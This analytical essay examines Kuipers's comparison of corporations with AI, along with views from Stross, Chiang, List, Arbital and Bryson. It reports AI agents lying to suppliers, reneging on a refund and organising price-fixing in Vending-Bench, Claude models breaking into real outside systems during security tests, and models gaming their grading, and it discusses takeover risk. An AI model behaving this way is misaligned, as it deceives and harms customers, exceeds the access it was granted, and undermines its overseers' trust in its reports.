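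In his 2023 article, Kuipers uses different payoffs, and the same adjustment narrowly fails. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. If your partner cooperates, adding 1 for cooperating and subtracting 1 for defecting gives you 4 either way, so you have no reason to prefer cooperating. Kuipers admits in the article that the strategy is "not robust" to the choice of values.

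This is a serious limitation because temptations vary in size, and a fixed bonus fails when the stakes are highest. If every prison sentence in the original game were ten times as long, the gap would have to exceed ten years. A company that values its good name at a fixed $10 million will keep its promises until breaking one is worth $11 million.

Kuipers answers the objection that the second table isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma by saying that "this is exactly the point". He thinks that when maximising utility leads to an outcome plainly worse than the alternatives, the model of the situation is probably wrong and needs changing. He recently repeated this argument, telling Mackenzie that "It is the model that is wrong, not the math."

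This is plausible as a claim about people. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $100, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Selfish players would offer a dollar and accept it, but Kuipers reports that people tend to offer $40 to $50 and reject less than about $30, so they evidently care about more than their own winnings. Game theorists can agree, since in their theory a utility should include everything the player cares about. But for a player who cares only about years in prison, the first table is correct and the dilemma remains. A company that pursues only shareholder value is much closer to that player than most people are.

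Some critics also want the model to include only objective quantities such as money or prison time. Kuipers answers that a good poker player has to judge an opponent's character, including their willingness to bluff. That is true, but the player uses this judgment to predict the opponent's moves and still wants only to win the money. In the original dilemma, prediction doesn't help, because defecting is better whatever the partner does.

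The adjusted game has the opposite problem. Cooperating is now better against any partner, so a player should cooperate even when certain of betrayal. If a robot with Kuipers's adjustment meets a partner without it, the robot serves four years and the partner goes free. The adjustment makes the robot trustworthy but gives it no reason to judge whether others are, although Kuipers's own account of ethics requires both. A less scrupulous company could easily exploit such a robot.

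Many researchers have tried to get cooperation by having the players meet repeatedly. A simple program called Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move, won two tournaments of repeated games. Kuipers thinks such solutions are fragile. For example, if both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. He is right about the theory, but unlike a fixed bonus, Tit for Tat protects a player against a partner who keeps defecting.

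### A fraud charge nobody checked

Kuipers writes that humans, AIs, corporations and governments all have to use simplified models to make decisions, because the world is too complicated to reason about in full. Decisions go wrong when a model leaves out something important and its users don't notice. He thinks that most people can tell when a model has failed and correct it, but that engineers have seldom given AI systems this ability.

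A case from Kuipers's 2020 chapter illustrates what happens when an institution and a program share a bad model. In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to evaluate unemployment insurance claims. If an applicant's information differed from the employer's, the system treated the difference as evidence of fraud by the applicant and sent a letter to the applicant's last known address. If no reply came within ten days, it imposed major financial penalties without human review. According to Kuipers, a later review of 22,427 charges filed between 2013 and 2015 found that nearly 21,000 of them (93%) were wrong.

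The model did not account for employers' mistakes or applicants who had moved house. A clerk following the same rule by hand would have made the same errors, but after a few angry phone calls they might have started to doubt the rule. In Kuipers's terms, the upstream decision point was the agency's decision to let the system impose penalties without review.

Kuipers lists MiDAS under algorithmic bias in his 2026 course readings, though the fault he describes was a bad rule rather than skewed data. The case also shows that an institution can behave this way without a profit motive, since Michigan's unemployment agency has no shareholders.

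### The company with no people in it

MiDAS replaced people at a single step. Kuipers's 2012 paper imagined a financial firm with no human workers or shareholders, which would be the end of that process. He thought companies might plausibly aim for this if they saw human work only as a means to an end. He doesn't say how a company without shareholders would work legally, but he suggests why it might still try to grow. In a footnote, he argues that increasing shareholder value really means increasing the assets, and so the power, of the corporation itself, which has to persuade shareholders to leave their money in it.

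Kuipers presents the replacement of employees as a worry about jobs. Elsewhere in the paper, he hopes that a corporation's members can supply it with a conscience. He doesn't connect the two ideas, but each person a company replaces is one fewer who might object, resign or talk to a journalist, and a company with no people would have no one to supply a conscience.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, much as a government funded by oil revenue has less reason to listen to its taxpayers. No AI has to seize power for this to happen. Each company or government replaces people because its competitors do, and people who lose economic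 influence then find it harder to get political protection.

This argument is stronger than the one about conscience because it doesn't require employees to be good. Even selfish workers can strike. It does assume that people will fail to use the law while they still can. A government could require human directors or tax automated firms, though any country that did so would bear the cost if other countries didn't do the same.

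An AI workforce might also bring a conscience, if its developers trained one into it, which would be close to what Kuipers proposed for robots in 2018. But that conscience might not survive inside a company. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", companies in which AI agents hold the keys and grant each other permissions. The agent holding the keys would have strong incentives to give broad permissions only to agents it is confident share its goals, as human founders choose cofounders who share their vision. This should make an A-corp more coherent. But if the agent holding the keys cares only about profit, it has good reason to keep agents with scruples away from anything important.

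### AI agents in business

In 2023, Kuipers thought corporations might be clearer examples of artificial decision-makers than the AIs of the time. He compared trusting an AI's decision to trusting a climbing rope, which either holds or doesn't. AI agents have since become capable enough for researchers to put them in charge of small businesses and observe what they do.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. In the first version, which Backlund and Petersson described in 2025, the problem was mainly competence. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed, for example because the model misread a delivery schedule.

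In February 2026, Andon Labs told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a simulated year. It finished with about $8,000 on average, but it lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. In a version with several competing machines, it organised the other agents into fixing prices, which let the sellers escape their own Prisoner's Dilemma at their customers' expense.

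The instruction was very close to the "Profit above all!" that Kuipers warned companies against, so the results reflect the goal as much as the model. Andon Labs also thought the model had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, and it might have treated real customers better. When Anthropic and Andon Labs let an earlier Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's office in 2025, it lost money, partly because staff kept talking it into discounts. That model was kinder to customers, but a model that gives in to whoever asks doesn't have much of a conscience either.

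Groups of agents raise a further problem. Shen and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with organisations of several agents on 12 tasks for a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The organisations did better at the business goals but behaved less ethically, even though developers had trained their models to behave well. Division of labour is one possible reason, since an agent that handles only part of a task, like a human employee in the same position, may never see what is wrong with the whole.

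## How does his view compare with other analogies between corporations and AI, and where do they fail?

In December 2017, two science fiction writers compared corporations to AI within two weeks of each other. Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. Chiang (2017) wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that we already live among machines with no insight, and "we just call them corporations".

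Boing Boing (2017) presented Stross and Chiang as sharing one view, and both sound a lot like Kuipers. Stross also compares employees to replaceable cells and points out that a company can get rid of its chief executive. Similar wording doesn't show influence, though, and Chiang's essay doesn't mention Kuipers. The comparison is also older than all three writers' versions of it. List credits the legal scholar Lawrence Solum with an early version in 1992.

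The three writers use the analogy for different purposes. Kuipers uses AI theory to understand corporations. Stross uses the history of corporations to predict how computers will affect society, and Chiang uses other people's fear of AI to criticise capitalism.

### Paperclips and strawberries

Stross starts from the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips and so converts all the metal in the solar system into them. He thinks companies already resemble it. Their stated goals differ, but a company that makes no money goes bust or gets bought by a bigger one, so every company has to pursue revenue. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final goals tend to need the same things to reach them.

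A company can need revenue without maximising it. A family restaurant that covers its costs can last for decades without trying to grow. Stross partly accepts this, since he says companies have several goals at once, including whatever the person in charge wants. He also credits regulation with making cars much safer, but he thinks it often fails because industry insiders end up running the regulator or the law arrives too late. For example, the EU's rule on website cookie notices took effect in 2011, but he thinks it would have been useful in the mid-1990s. He expects the law to do even worse against faster machines.

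Chiang starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. He says such an AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether your actions are a good idea. The people who run companies have this ability, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. Chiang suggests technologists find the strawberry story believable because their own companies behave that way. He wants companies to "wake up" to the consequences of what they do.

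Insight plays much the same role for Chiang as conscience does for Kuipers, although it requires thought rather than feeling. But insight may not be enough, because a tobacco executive can understand exactly what cigarettes do and still sell them.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in his reply to Chiang, Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Facebook "knows", through its staff, that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but it has no incentive to act on this. He expects a superintelligence to understand human values in the same way without caring about them. He accepts that companies and AIs are alike in some respects, but he objects to Chiang using the likeness to dismiss the fear of AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he writes, and nobody concludes from this that we will never have fusion power.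 He adds that the worry originated with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not in Silicon Valley.

Alexander is right that if companies do harm by pursuing one goal too hard, that is some reason to expect trouble from a machine that does the same. Chiang separately argues that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it might just as well turn out to be a benevolent genie. This isn't very reassuring, because someone would still have to make sure we got the genie. He later attacked the idea of runaway self-improvement more directly in an essay described in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

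Kuipers avoids Alexander's objection because he never uses the danger of companies as evidence that machines are safe. In 2012 he called the risk from machines very small but gave no reason.

### Who is to blame for a sunken ferry?

List takes the comparison more literally than the others. He treats a group agent as a special case of AI that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics. He mainly wants to know who is responsible when such an agent does harm.

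In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry blamed sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List calls this a responsibility gap. He would close it by holding the company itself responsible and penalising it through its assets or its licence to operate. He thinks AI can create similar gaps, since a driverless car might kill someone even if its designers, owner and regulators had all been careful.

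As List says, the usefulness of blaming something doesn't show that it is fit to take the blame. In *Group Agency*, he and Pettit say that to be fit for blame, an agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. None of these conditions requires feelings, but Kuipers thinks a company without feelings can't take responsibility as a person does.

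They may both be right, because they are describing different parts of responsibility. A ferry company can't feel remorse, but it can pay compensation and make someone check that the doors are shut, which are more useful to passengers than remorse.

| | What counts as AI | Use of the comparison | Danger from machine AI | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuipers (2012) | Corporate entities, as well as machines | AI theory explains corporations | "Very small" risk of takeover | Clear responsibilities for companies, and use of their members' moral sense |
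| Stross | Corporations, as "slow AIs" | Corporate history warns us about computers | Little sign of self-directed AI, but fast tools that outrun the law | Regulation, though it often fails |
| Chiang | Corporations, as machines without insight | Fear of AI tells us about capitalism | Doubtful; the power of big tech companies worries him more | Companies that question their own goals, and regulation |
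| List | Group agents, as AI on social hardware | Theory of group agents guides AI policy | Serious harm in high-stakes uses; superintelligence "extremely hypothetical" | AI that can act morally, or someone who accepts liability for it |

### Why Boeing would lose at Go

Some people claim that corporations are already superintelligent, which is a stronger claim than any in the table. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the fullest case against it.

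Arbital first argues that companies beat individuals only at work that people can divide up. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a crowd who chose their moves together over the internet. Arbital suggests that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies often seem worse at it than their own chief executives.

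Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a team always uses the best idea that any member has. On these assumptions the team's idea averages about 150 with 100 members and about 165 with 1,000, so the extra 900 people add only 15 points. (Miles gives lower figures, about 125 and 135, which don't match the spread he states, but they level off in the same way.)

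Even this is generous to companies, because it assumes that managers recognise the best idea when they hear it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator first took for a mistake, but it turned out to be crucial. Miles doubts that a committee would have approved the move.

Companies are also limited to the speed of human thought. A thousand clerks can add up a long list of numbers faster than one clerk, but many decisions have to wait for earlier ones, and each takes as long as people need to think it through and discuss it. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control companies at all. A company also can't redesign its employees' brains, whereas an AI might improve its own algorithms. An AI might also add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, while a company has to hire strangers and explain things to them.

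Finally, people hold companies back from inside and outside. An executive may turn down a profitable crime for fear of prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the risk would get only part of the benefit. And no company has ever been so far ahead that it could ignore its competitors, its customers and the government, which can all think as fast as it can.

Most of this doesn't apply to Kuipers, who never called corporations superintelligent. He even anticipated the example of Go, writing that "design by committee" is "justly reviled" and that individuals are far better than companies at innovative design. Boeing's airliners suggest that he overstated the advantage of individuals.

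The points about members and rivals do affect Kuipers's argument. If the people in a company restrain it, its lack of a conscience matters less. But this restraint works best when the harm would reach the people inside. A board would refuse to turn its own members into paperclips, but Arbital accepts that tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards the outside world. Kuipers worries mostly about harms to people outside the company.

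Rivalry between corporations is a bigger problem for the darkest passage of the 2012 paper, where Kuipers imagines a conflict between "genus *homo*" and "genus *corporation*". In it, people would face subjugation but not extinction, like the chicken and the dairy cow. But corporations don't all take the same side. An oil company and an insurer may want opposite climate laws, and by Kuipers's own definition the governments and unions that resist corporations are corporate entities too.

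Companies still have some interests in common, such as lower corporate taxes. The comparison with cows also implies a warning that Kuipers doesn't make explicit. Farmers keep cows because they need milk, and companies keep people because they need workers and customers. According to the argument about gradual disempowerment, AI will erode companies' dependence on people.

### Someone the law can frighten

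Joanna Bryson, who teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, said in an interview for Philosophy Talk's *Could Robots Be Persons?* (2022) that she didn't find it useful to think of corporations as AI. In her view, corporations are legal persons because they consist of people, and a corporation deserves that status exactly to the extent that the law can deter it as it would deter people.

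In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, Bryson concludes that human justice can't dissuade artefacts. People dread prison partly because they evolved to dread isolation. An engineer could program a robot to count the time since it last saw anyone, but Bryson doesn't think this would motivate it as loneliness motivates us. If the law made an AI a legal person, its manufacturer could use it as "the ultimate shell company", shifting liability onto something that doesn't care what happens to it.

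Bryson's objection to the label is weaker than her argument about deterrence. Bryson (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence and Pro-Social Behaviour*, separates intelligence from agency, since a calculator does arithmetic without goals of its own. But a footnote in the same chapter describes search companies as "intelligent and motivated agents", which is close to what Kuipers says. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, rejects legal personhood for any artefact and adds that corporations "are also not people". Kuipers agrees and would stop calling companies persons altogether, while CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) keeps "persons" for entities that the law creates and reserves "people" for human beings.

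The argument about deterrence fills a gap in Kuipers's account. He complains that some companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. If Bryson is right, the law can get around this by personally threatening the managers, who can be frightened even if the company can't. The argument also explains why Kuipers's imagined firm with no people would be so dangerous, since the law would have nobody to frighten.

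Bryson's argument counts against List's suggestion that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves. It is much weaker against List's alternative, in which a person or company accepts liability before anyone uses the system.

### Do machines still lack imagination?

In 2012 Kuipers wrote that computers were far behind individual people at envisioning things that don't yet exist. That is no longer true in at least one field. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds.

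The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, some of the imagination behind the proof was human. But even with a good hint, it takes a lot of imagination to find a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for generations. Mathematical imagination is only one kind, so the proof doesn't show that an AI could have invented the iPhone.

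The result is also relevant to Arbital's comparison. If all the agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, as much as 440 people each working 2,000 hours a year. A company couldn't get the same result by hiring 10,000 mathematicians for four days, because they would spend most of that time explaining things to one another. An organisation of AI agents can therefore be as large as a big company but much faster.

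### Power that nobody handed over

By 2022 Kuipers had some reasons for doubting that AI would suddenly become superintelligent. Exponential growth slows when resources run short, and small errors about the present make the distant future hard to predict. Both points are true, but neither shows that the limit is near human ability. Growth might slow only after AI had far surpassed us, and an AI that wanted to defeat us would only have to predict better than we do.

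He also argued that the real threat is "super-power" rather than superintelligence, such as when people put an AI much less intelligent than a human in control of nuclear weapons. This is a good warning, and Michigan's unemployment agency made a smaller mistake of the same kind when it let MiDAS impose penalties without review. But he assumes that people decide how much power an AI gets.

That assumption looks weaker after 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

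These incidents fell far short of a takeover, and they partly support Kuipers, since people made the mistake that let the models out. But the models used their hacking skills to enter systems that nobody had put them in charge of. A sufficiently capable AI can acquire power that nobody meant to give it, so intelligence and power are harder to separate than Kuipers suggests.

Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". This is one person's forecast, but his reason for it should worry Kuipers in particular. Christiano fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Kuipers makes the same complaint about "Profit above all!" and about the Prisoner's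 Dilemma, where he blames a measure of success that leaves out what matters. It is therefore hard to see how he could still call the risk very small.

### Which is the real danger?

People who say that corporations are "the real danger" often mean that we should worry less about AI. Arbital calls this derailing unless they have first shown that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. Equally, the harm corporations do now, such as poisoning a river, is no less serious because an AI might one day do something worse.

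Corporate harm and AI takeover are separate dangers, but the first could help cause the second. An AI company's incentives can create the same problem as a factory's pollution, with much higher stakes. Suppose the company believes its rivals will release a powerful model next month. If it waits until it knows how to control its own model, it may lose the market. If it doesn't wait, it keeps the profits, while other people would bear almost all of the damage from a disaster.

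AI could also make ordinary corporate harm worse. Schneier (2023), in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, quotes a later essay in which Chiang asks how we can keep AI from becoming another McKinsey, his example of a consultancy that helps companies cut costs at their workers' expense. Oxford Law Blogs' *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* (2024) asks whether replacing human directors with AI would make much difference, given the constraints boards already work under. Arbital's list suggests that it would. Human directors are slow, disagree with each other, fear prison, and depend on the same environment as everyone else.

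Stricter rules for companies would therefore reduce both dangers but eliminate neither. A government laboratory with no shareholders could still lose control of an AI, and an obedient AI could still help a company poison a river.
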